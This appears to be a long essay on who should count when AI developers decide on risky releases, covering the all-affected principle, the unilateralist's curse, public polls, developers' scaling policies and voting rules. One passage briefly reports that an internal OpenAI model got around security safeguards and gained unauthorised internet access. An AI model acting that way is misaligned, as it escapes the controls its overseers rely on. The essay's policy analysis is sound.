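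Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. But random votes rarely cancel out exactly. If a thousand people have a stake and vote unanimously, and a million others vote at random, the thousand get their way only 84% of the time. If the thousand split 60 to 40, their majority wins only 58% of the time. Lagerspetz points out that it would be more sensible for people without a stake to abstain, but that in practice many vote out of prejudice or a wish to run other people's lives. If the million leaned even 50.1% to 49.9% against the thousand, the thousand would usually lose.

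Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that each vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects the voter. That would reverse the result in the earlier example, where the 100,000 winners have a million units at stake in total and the million losers have half a million. The rule would be hard to apply to AI, because the developer would have to settle the disputed risk before it could weight the votes. Somebody who thinks a release could kill everyone will say that each person's life is at stake, while somebody who thinks it is safe will say that only slightly cheaper software is.

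Some philosophers doubt that being affected by a decision entitles anyone to a vote on it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) rejects three common justifications for such a vote: that it protects people's interests, lets them govern themselves, or increases welfare. But a developer can take the people at risk seriously without giving them a vote. Fung and Gray describe weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on the decision maker to review the effects on others. They also suggest using the all-affected principle to trigger an investigation when a decision seriously harms people who had no way to influence it. A developer could apply this idea before a release by publishing a list of the groups most likely to be harmed, inviting their objections and answering them.

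### Abroad and in the future

A national vote can be democratic and still endanger people who have no part in it. Arrhenius gives a hypothetical example in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, in which the American government plans a nuclear test and lets its citizens choose the site. Fallout will hurt Americans if the test is in Nevada and Mexicans if it is near the border, so the citizens vote for the border. Arrhenius also cites the real case of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built across the water from Copenhagen, where the Danes would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. They could lobby the Swedes but had hardly any democratic influence over the site.

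People can easily copy a model's weights across borders, so a developer that consults only its own country's public will miss most of the people at risk. It cannot consult everyone in the world, but it can look for groups abroad that are unusually exposed, such as hospitals in poor countries that run old software and have nobody to repair it.

Future people cannot take part even in theory. Lagerspetz notes that they cannot authorise anyone to represent them, so appointing someone to speak for them would not give them a say, though it might still improve the decision. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, goes further and argues that we cannot affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not breach the all-affected principle. A well-known argument for a view of this kind is that big decisions change which people are born, and a decision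 cannot have made people worse off if they would never have existed without it.

Even if Tännsjö is right, a developer can include future lives when it estimates a step's value to everyone, but it would be wrong to describe the result as those people's consent. For the most extreme risks, Tännsjö's point matters less than it seems to, because a disaster that prevented future generations from existing would also kill nearly everyone living now, and people living now can object.

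### Ellsberg's two electorates

Counting the people at risk does not necessarily make a developer more cautious. An example from outside AI is Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that a vote among the insiders cleared to read the documents would presumably have forbidden the leak, while a vote that included outsiders might have allowed it.

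On evidence alone, the insiders had a strong case for having their restraint counted, since they could read the documents and outsiders could not. But they had agreed to keep secrets, and their careers depended on doing so. Soldiers who might be sent to Vietnam, their families and the Vietnamese had the strongest moral claims, but most of them were outsiders. They could hardly have voted on releasing the documents without learning what was in them, so Ellsberg would have had to guess their verdict, and someone who already wants to publish is likely to guess that they would approve.

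The wider vote probably favours the leak because secrecy protected the insiders while others bore the harm of the war. Widening the vote favours restraint when insiders would gain from acting and outsiders would bear the danger, as when a company makes money from a risky release. Both situations could arise at the same AI company, whose staff might vote to publish a model the public would want kept private and to hide an alarming test result the public would want to see.

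Bostrom and colleagues warn that history may make acting alone look better than it is, because people remember the successes more readily than the failures. Ellsberg's case therefore doesn't show that leaks usually do good, but it does show that counting more or fewer actors is no substitute for a developer deciding how cautious or bold to be.

### What a poll can tell a developer

Pollsters often ask the public about AI. AP-NORC's September 2026 poll of American adults, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), covered the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% called it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.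 Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

People can dislike the pace of AI development for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. The public's desire for a slower pace does not seem to come from expecting more disasters than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the typical member of the public thought a serious AI-driven disaster by 2050 was much less likely than the typical expert did. That survey and AP-NORC's asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.

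The 64% is almost no evidence about whether a particular release is dangerous. Respondents would have given the same answers that September whether the next model released was dangerous or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. To get better evidence, a developer would have to ask about the release itself and explain what the model can do. Even then, the answers would be weak evidence, because respondents have limited knowledge and share many of the same errors.

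The poll is more useful for finding out what people want protected. Fewer than half of Americans rate competing with China as highly important, while eight in ten give that rating to the aim that a risky release would put at risk. A developer that defends such a release as necessary to compete with China may be right about the benefits of competing, but it cannot claim that the public has already accepted the trade-off.

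### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would give the public a veto over the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

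The statement counts scientists because they can judge the danger, and the public because it would bear the danger. It lets neither group approve a project alone. Suppose each group is as accurate as the lone actor in the model of the unilateralist's curse, and their errors are independent. Both would approve a step worth −1 only 2.5% of the time, compared with 16% for one group alone. But 29% of the time, at least one would block a step worth +1. That may be a good tradeoff for superintelligence, where a mistake could be permanent, but a poor one for an ordinary model.

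Either condition could also be very hard to meet. The statement does not define "broad" or "strong". Experts who spent up to 100 hours discussing AI risk with people who disagreed with them still did not reach agreement, so a safe method might exist for years before most scientists accepted it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

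The organisers also commissioned a poll. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, since someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to get there first. The institute's co-founder, Anthony Aguirre, said that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable and that nobody building these systems had, but the poll covered only Americans.

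The signatures are weaker evidence of public opinion than the poll, because people who oppose superintelligence are the ones who sign. A developer can't learn from either whether people would object to a model well short of superintelligence.

### Broad authority or a few careful judges

William Saunders, who opposed releasing OpenAI's most dangerous systems while working there, would apply a similar idea to all high-risk decisions. The first principle in his *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority for your decisions as is possible". He starts with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders mostly hid it from Congress, and thinks anyone running such a project should need an extremely good reason not to inform the legislature. Where the risk is worldwide, he thinks they should ideally involve people in other countries, and measure public opinion directly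 rather than trust governments to represent it when there has been no public debate.

Saunders accepts that secrecy and lack of time limit how far anyone can do this, but he thinks a fear of leaks should settle the matter only when intelligence points to a specific threat. He also suggests asking people about hypothetical situations in advance, which reveals nothing about a real one. Ellsberg could not have described the Pentagon Papers to the public, but a pollster could have asked whether an official should publish proof that the government is misleading people about a war. A developer could similarly ask people now what they would want it to do if a future model turned out to be able to attack hospitals.

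Saunders wants, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest to take part in the decision. He would not rely only on people with a lot of money or power at stake, or on those who have worked hard to make the system safe, because they also find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

A reader replied by quoting *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (Habryka, 2019), which argues that the larger the group you answer to, the simpler the principles you can act on. A very large audience will hold you to the lowest common denominator of its values, which rarely matches what you would think right after careful reflection. When an organisation tries to answer to "the public", somebody misunderstands each statement it makes. It therefore says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only its public relations department speaks. Habryka would choose a much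 smaller group that he trusts to examine his actions closely, ideally in a way that a wider audience can follow, as auditors and the boards of charities do. But he warns against a group so small or like-minded that nobody notices when you contradict yourself.

Saunders partly conceded, calling his principle under-defined and possibly too idealistic, and said he had become less optimistic about it. He still thought its direction was right and that a developer should at least be trying to answer to a wider group of people, even if it moves cautiously for fear of breaking something.

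Habryka argues persuasively that a few people who spend a month with a release's test results will notice things that millions answering a pollster cannot. But one of his examples is OpenAI's nonprofit board, and Saunders lost trust in that board's ability to govern after the leadership crisis of November 2023. A group that the developer picks because it trusts the members also has no authority from the people at risk, so it cannot consent on their behalf, however carefully it reads the evidence.

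A panel drawn by lot could do some of both jobs. If 64% of a population object to something, a majority of 51 people chosen at random will object about 98% of the time, so a small panel can reflect the wider public well at the start. It can then study the tests, question critics and the developer, and publish its reasons. Its members may change their minds, and the developer could compare their first and last votes to see how much of the objection remains after they have studied the evidence. The developer should not choose the experts who brief the panel, because it could then steer the result.

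### Who sets the limit and who measures the risk

One appealing compromise is to let the public decide how much risk is acceptable and let experts estimate how much there is. This respects the public's moral claim without asking people who lack the expertise to assess a cyberattack. The two groups could also work separately, since a legislature or a panel could set a limit long before any developer reached it.

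Suppose the public would accept up to a 1% chance of disaster from a certain kind of release. If one group of experts puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 0.1%, the developer can go ahead. If the estimates are 2% and 12%, it must stop. Nobody needs to decide which group is right in either case. But if the estimates are 0.3% and 3%, the limit falls between them. Their ordinary average is 1.65%, which is too high, while their geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together) is 0.95%, which is low enough. The choice of average would then decide the release, and that choice depends partly on how cautious to be when experts disagree, which the public was supposed to decide.

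People also cannot sensibly set a limit on risk without knowing what they would get in return and what would happen otherwise. Saunders thought even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the first nuclear test would destroy all life would probably have been too high. He also suggested that the benefits of a dangerous step might need to be ten times the harms. In reply, a reader gave the example of an American government project with an 8% chance of letting AI take over and a less careful Chinese project with a 50% chance. A tenfold margin would stop the American project even if stopping it left the world in more danger. Saunders gave up the margin and said he might prefer to require a 95% chance of doing net good, after allowing for one's own bias. A fixed public limit of 1% could also block a step that made the world safer, so the public needs to decide how much a step may add to the risk the world would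 face without it.

Experts could also influence the result by choosing which harms to measure. If they estimate only the chance of a catastrophe, they leave out job losses, which AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to prevent about as much as a loss of control. The public should therefore choose the harms as well as the limit. The compromise is workable with those changes, but it needs a body that can put the questions to the public and make the answers binding.

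### Can governments stand in for their publics?

An elected legislature is the obvious candidate to represent the public. Citizens have already authorised it to decide for them, it can hire experts and hear from people at risk, and it can bind every developer in its jurisdiction. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to existing institutions, such as laws, when doing so would lift the unilateralist's curse if everyone did the same. A government may also have information that its citizens lack.

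The American government has not been a reliable guide to what Americans think about AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted slowing AI development because of competition with China, while 64% of adults thought the pace too fast and 67% disapproved of his handling of the issue. Few thought that either main party had an advantage on AI. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, so an election win is weak evidence that they support the winner's position on any one of them. A president may have good reasons to overrule public opinion on AI, but a developer should not then cite the president's support as proof of public support.

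Governments can also lack the staff to represent anyone on such a technical subject. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise the state's attorney general. Saunders thought the division could have recruited people who understood AI and represented the public in high-risk decisions. Anthropic successfully pressed for the division's removal from the bill, arguing that its mandate was vague and that, depending on its political agenda, it might harm start-ups as well as the developers of the largest models. That is a fair worry about any new agency, but without one, the companies continued to make these decisions themselves.

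A developer can infer even less from a government's silence than from its encouragement. Texas did nothing about the billionaire in Fung and Gray's example because it did not care, and a legislature may fail to forbid a release because it has never heard of the model. A considered decision to permit something after public hearings deserves much more weight than the absence of a law.

A government that represents its own people perfectly still does not represent people in other countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if each developer defers to its national law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between nations, because the government with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it. Suppose ten governments each follow a majority vote of five independent advisers, so that each wrongly permits a step worth −1 3% of the time. The chance that at least one permits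 it is still about 27%.

A fair vote in every country wouldn't solve this either, since the Americans in Arrhenius's example could still vote to send their fallout to Mexico. Goodin (2011) would ideally put no limit on who votes, but argues in *Democratically Binding* that democracy should limit what it puts to a vote. The power to impose a serious danger on outsiders is a good candidate for such a limit.

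A developer should obey its own government's prohibition even if it disagrees, but its government's permission does not settle what it owes to people in other countries. Foreign governments can speak for some of them. If Denmark objects to a Swedish reactor near its border, Sweden has reason to listen even if its own engineers think the plant is safe, because the Danish government is speaking for people who would have to leave their homes in an accident. When people cannot vote their government out, its objection is less reliable evidence of what they want. A developer could then look for other evidence, such as surveys or the views of hospitals and local organisations, and should not treat people's silence as consent where speaking up is dangerous.

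## Rivals who will not defer in return

A developer that holds back from a step because others object may then see a rival take the same step anyway. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project affecting the whole world. Four agree to hold a majority vote and abide by the result. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead with the project whatever the others decide.

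Bostrom and colleagues offer two arguments for excluding the fifth nation. The fairness argument is that the four each give up some freedom to decide for themselves, while the fifth would influence their decisions without giving up any of its own. The incentive argument is that nations have more reason to abide by votes if only those that do so can take part.

The fairness argument works only against actors that could make this sacrifice but refuse to. If fairness required the sacrifice from every voter, the public could never vote on a release, because it has no power to release anything and so has nothing to give up.

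The incentive may also be weaker than it looks. Taken literally, the four would be voting on a project that the fifth would carry out anyway. Their vote matters more if the fifth is undecided and intends to follow its own estimate. In that case, under the model of the unilateralist's curse, a project worth −1 goes ahead 17% of the time, compared with 58% if all five act alone and 3% if all five abide by the vote. Almost all of the 17% comes from the fifth nation acting on its own estimate.

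That figure is the same whether or not the fifth nation has a vote. If the fifth nation favours the project, it goes ahead however the others vote. If it opposes the project, three of the other four must be in favour, because three is a majority of both five and four. The fifth nation loses nothing by being excluded from the vote, so the threat of exclusion will not change its behaviour unless the four can also withhold something it wants, such as their test data or a say over projects it cannot carry out alone.

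Neither argument gives the four a reason to ignore the fifth's estimate. If they act on the average of their own estimates, they wrongly approve a project worth −1 in 2.3% of cases. Including an equally accurate estimate from the fifth lowers this to 1.3%. They can deny the fifth a vote and still ask for its estimate, preferably with the data behind it, since a nation that wants their approval may exaggerate. They should also find out whether the fifth studied the project before deciding, because a nation that refuses to be bound by a vote may still have judged the evidence carefully.

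### Evidence about danger and the effect of restraint

When a rival decides to go ahead, that is some evidence that the step is safe, because the rival may have judged it so. It also means that the developer's own restraint will achieve less, because the step will happen anyway. These effects can differ greatly in size, and a developer that confuses them may conclude that the step is safe merely because it cannot stop the rival from taking it.

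Suppose a developer thinks a release is 60% likely to be harmful, and a rival with a large commercial stake makes a similar release. By the earlier calculation for an actor with a private gain of 2, the rival's decision is only 1.2 times as likely if the release is beneficial as if it is harmful, so the probability of harm falls to 56%. The developer has almost as much reason as before to think the release is dangerous, but it may have lost most of its power to prevent the harm.

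To estimate how much harm its restraint would prevent, the developer can use

D = (1 − q)H + qm

Here H is the harm if anyone makes the release, q is the chance that a rival makes it anyway, and m is the extra harm from a second release. The table uses H = 100.

| Chance that a rival goes ahead anyway | Harm prevented if a second release adds nothing | Harm prevented if a second release adds 20 |
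|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 28 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Even in the bottom row, the developer does no harm by holding back, so "they will do it anyway" is a reason to go ahead only if going ahead also does some good. For example, staying at the frontier might let a careful developer do safety research worth 10 to the world. If a second release adds no harm, the developer should then go ahead once q exceeds 90%, but if it adds 20 in harm, the developer should hold back however reckless its rivals are.

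Restraint can also change q. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices spread between companies. When new recruits chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If a developer's example lowered the chance of a rival's release from 95% to 85%, its restraint would prevent 15 units of harm instead of 5, which is more than the research benefit of 10. But Amodei has an interest in believing that Anthropic has this influence, and he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field, which raises the chance that rivals will take the next risky step.

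### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, replaced that commitment. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

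Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is about what restraint achieves and is not evidence that the models are any safer.

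The argument has some force as a claim about effects, because a company that stops while five others continue may prevent little harm. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Giving up the commitment in advance may have made that situation more likely by showing competitors that Anthropic would not stop alone.

The argument also depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which its critics dispute. Some safety researchers who have broken with the company argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If they are right, the research benefit in the earlier example could be zero or negative, and a rival's carelessness would no longer justify going ahead. In November a coalition organised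 by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and the organisers cited the February change among their reasons.

### Which competitors the policy counts

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current, and an appendix to that version describes three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
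|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
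| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

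The company may be close to this point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, a testing organisation, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

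Anthropic could have a highly capable model and still not be bound by either promise to delay. One promise requires clear evidence that Anthropic is ahead, which would be hard to find with OpenAI level on public scores and both companies holding stronger models in private. The other requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards. One careless company would keep that promise from applying, and so would a careful but secretive one, because Anthropic could not confirm its safeguards.

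This condition also becomes harder to meet as the field grows, so the promise is less likely to apply as the unilateralist's curse gets stronger. If each competitor independently has a 90% chance of showing that it is careful, all of them will do so 81% of the time when Anthropic has two competitors, but only 53% of the time when it has six. Over the same range, from three capable developers to seven, the chance that somebody takes a harmful step worth −1 rises from 40% to 70%.

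The first promise also requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, so it does not commit Anthropic to delay in doubtful cases. Anthropic could have promised to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was about to catch up, which would have required it to delay when in doubt. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement. This would include judging how careful its competitors are, and Anthropic stands to profit if it finds them careless.

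These promises depend on the models competitors will soon have and the safeguards they use, not on whether competitors think a step is dangerous. Competitors' restraint could still have an effect. If every other developer stopped short of a highly capable model, Anthropic would have a clear lead and would have to show that its own model was safe. But if a respected rival warned of a danger and kept building, the appendix would not require Anthropic to treat the warning as evidence. Anthropic would have to do that in its ordinary risk assessment.

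If Anthropic decides that the risk from the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, the policy requires it to publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. These requirements should make it harder for the company to present evidence that its rivals are worse as evidence that its own model is safe, but they do not oblige it to stop.

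Anthropic can also pause when none of its promises requires it to. It clarified this in version 3.1, in April 2026, and the current version adds that in other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The delay it announced in November suggests that it takes this option seriously.

### When a rival lowers its safeguards

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its preparedness framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

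One careless rival can free either OpenAI or Anthropic from an obligation. OpenAI's requirements apply from the start, though a rival's release may loosen them, while Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only once it has strong evidence about all of them. A company that knew nothing about its rivals would therefore keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause but have no duty to delay under Anthropic's promise.

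OpenAI's test of overall risk resembles calculating how much harm restraint would prevent. After a rival releases a model, OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little harm if criminals can already do the same things with the rival's model. But removing the safeguards would still add harm if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier for criminals to use.

Several developers could each pass this test and together do serious damage. If five developers loosened their safeguards and each added half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, that chance would rise by 2.5 points, even though every company could call its own contribution small. Each company could also use the previous one's adjustment to excuse its own. A developer should therefore ask how much risk would follow if every company in its position made the same adjustment, which is the kind of question the principle of conformity requires.

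### The calls to slow down

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis backed the call. Between them they led most of the largest American labs, so a developer might reasonably have wondered whether its rivals were now ready to defer.

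Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A developer would be wrong to count him as opposed to all further training.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two need governments and rivals to cooperate.

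Competition and the profit motive stood in the way of a slowdown, and one limited to American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn other developers of a danger, but it would not commit anyone to slowing down. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, two months after the American leaders made their appeal.

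### Whether to count a promise before anyone keeps it

An executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" may be sincere, but the offer commits the company to nothing until the others accept. It is some evidence that the executive thinks the pace is dangerous. But executives at rival companies have watched much the same technology, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. The offer is also evidence of what the executive's company would do, which a developer needs to forecast.

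Suppose a developer would gain 10, compared with continuing to race, if it and its three rivals all slowed down, and would lose 4 if it slowed down and any rival kept racing. It should slow down if the chance that all three rivals will do the same exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. If each rival is 60% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all three will is 22%, so the developer should keep racing. If each is 70% likely, the chance is 34%, and it should slow down. Four companies that all prefer a slower race could therefore keep racing because each slightly underestimates how likely the others are to slow down.

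A short pause can get around this problem. If the developer would lose only 1 when nobody followed, and would get the same gain of 10 when everyone did, about a 9% chance of success would justify pausing. Pausing also gives rivals better evidence of a company's willingness to slow down than another statement would. The developer should therefore count other companies' stated willingness even before any of them has slowed down, because it can justify a small first move that would be pointless among companies determined to race.

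A developer's promise not to act should not yet count as restraint. With three capable developers, the chance that at least one takes a harmful step worth −1 is 40%, and it would fall to 29% if one of them reliably gave up the option to act. If that developer has only promised to do so, and is 60% likely to mean it, the chance is 34%, so treating the promise as certain would understate the risk.

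OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training rather than only making statements. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its own delay of at least six weeks.

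A rival deciding whether its own model is safe should give more weight to OpenAI's delay, because OpenAI found a specific failure. Any developer with a similar model has reason to look for the same failure, even if OpenAI resumes training the next day. Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence of any particular danger but stronger evidence about whether the company will slow down without an emergency, so it should count for more when a rival is deciding whether to trust a joint slowdown.

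Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, rather than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's plan. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says the 14 days may grow. For now, other developers should count on 14 days of restraint from Anthropic and treat the remaining 46 to 76 as an offer that depends on what they do.

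Slowing down alone may also hurt companies less than they fear. Both have acknowledged that it puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay. One morning's trading may reflect other news, and it is weak evidence of what the company will lose if a rival overtakes it.

Some of the benefits did not depend on rivals, so restraint can be useful even if not everyone joins. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Better security makes a model harder to steal, including for rivals that would never agree to slow down.

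In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A rival could more easily count such proposals if they included a date, a specific action and a condition that others could check. For example, a company could promise to wait 60 days before using each new model for research if at least two of its three closest rivals promised the same and let evaluators verify it. If each rival were 60% likely to agree, the promise would have a 65% chance of taking effect, compared with 22% if it required all three. The company would still have to judge how much harm the remaining rival could do in those 60 days. It could limit this risk by agreeing to only one wait before deciding whether to continue.

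## How the decision rule changes whom to count, with a worked case

A promise to pause is much more likely to take effect if it needs two of three rivals to agree than if it needs all three. The rule matters just as much when a developer combines other actors' judgements. Depending on the rule, counting more actors can make a mistake less likely or make it almost certain that the developer won't act.

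Two papers on other subjects show how much a decision rule can affect what a group does, even when its members stay the same. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) models organisations whose members have different attitudes to risk. An organisation is more cautious if all its members must approve a gamble, and more risk-seeking if any one of them can approve it alone. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) compares ways for a coalition of four to vote on retaliating against an adversary. One scheme gives the members 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 votes. The last three have only 1.5 votes in total, so the first has a veto whenever the coalition needs more than that to act. Another scheme uses weights of 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8 to reflect technology and competence. It did better than equal votes when some members were more likely than others to vote correctly.

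### Stopping after a fixed number of objections

In September 2019, an online forum gave 125 of its members codes that could each take down its front page for a day, as an exercise in trusting people not to use them. One member offered to hand over a code in return for an extra $1,672 donation to charity, and promised to withdraw the offer if two other code holders objected. Two did, and the member withdrew it.

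Rohin Shah argued for going with the majority instead. He criticized rules like this one for ignoring how many people could have objected. If the number of objections needed is far below half the group, good steps will fail, and if it is far above half, bad ones will go ahead. Under the assumptions used so far, even a step worth +2 would draw at least two objections from 124 people 78% of the time.

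The table shows what happens to a rule of stopping after three objections as the group grows.

| Actors asked | A step worth −1 goes ahead | A step worth +1 does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 20% |
| 20 | almost never | 64% |
| 100 | almost never | almost always |

With three actors, the three-objection rule lets any one of them push the step through, which is the unilateralist's curse in its original form. With five, it becomes a majority vote, and with a hundred, it is practically a ban. A developer that says "we stopped because three experts objected" should therefore also say how many experts considered the question and what the others answered, so that people can judge the decision. The forum member went some way towards this by leaving open the possibility of a broader poll.

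### Vetoes and majorities in a larger group

Under a veto rule, one objection is enough to block a step. Suppose a step's true value is +1 and each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting to it. Widening the group from five actors to 20 makes a majority vote far more reliable, but it raises the chance of a veto from 58% to about 97%. With 20 actors, a majority objects in only about one case in 15,000.

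Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft that condemned Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks. Some vetoes only protect national interests, but the United States justified this one by appealing to the common good, which a single country can misjudge.

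*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* applies the same idea to publishing. An author acts unilaterally by posting something that others think harmful, but so does a reviewer who blocks a post that every other reviewer thinks is fine. The essay also suggests that people sometimes cite the curse to justify censorship that really protects an interest group's power. One reader replied that reviewers can avoid the problem by voting. An AI developer with a safety board could likewise have the members vote on a release, instead of letting any one of them stop it.

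Where actors hold vetoes, Armstrong points out that each should raise its estimate of the benefit, just as actors who can go ahead alone should lower theirs. By the earlier method for finding thresholds, each of 20 veto holders should object only if its own estimate is below about −1.8. They would then block a step worth +1 about 5% of the time instead of 97%, and let through a step worth −1 about 1% of the time. But all of them have to show this restraint. If one still objects to anything it rates below zero, the chance of blocking the +1 step rises from about 5% to 20%.

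Shared errors also make a veto less likely to block a good step. With a correlation of 0.5 between the 20 actors' errors, the chance that at least one objects to a step worth +1 falls from 97% to about 65%. The same correlation makes majority rule less accurate, and it now wrongly rejects the step about 8% of the time.

The case for a large electorate rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Owen, Grofman and Feld set out its conditions in *Proving a distribution free generalization of Condorcet*. Voters choose independently between two equally likely answers, and each is right with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% if that probability is above one half and falls towards zero if it is below. For example, if each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right only 16% of the time. A developer should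 therefore not expect adding voters to help on a question where most people start from the same misconception.

*Jury Theorems* calls the assumption of independence "highly problematic". *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* illustrates why with a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different gurus and all disagree with the first. If we count heads, the first guru's opinion is the majority view and everyone who disagrees is a unilateralist. Suppose the population is 100 people, and the guru and the ten dissenters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is then also right 70% of the time, because it always votes as the guru does. Giving the guru's followers one vote between them would raise that to 92%, if the dissenters judge independently.

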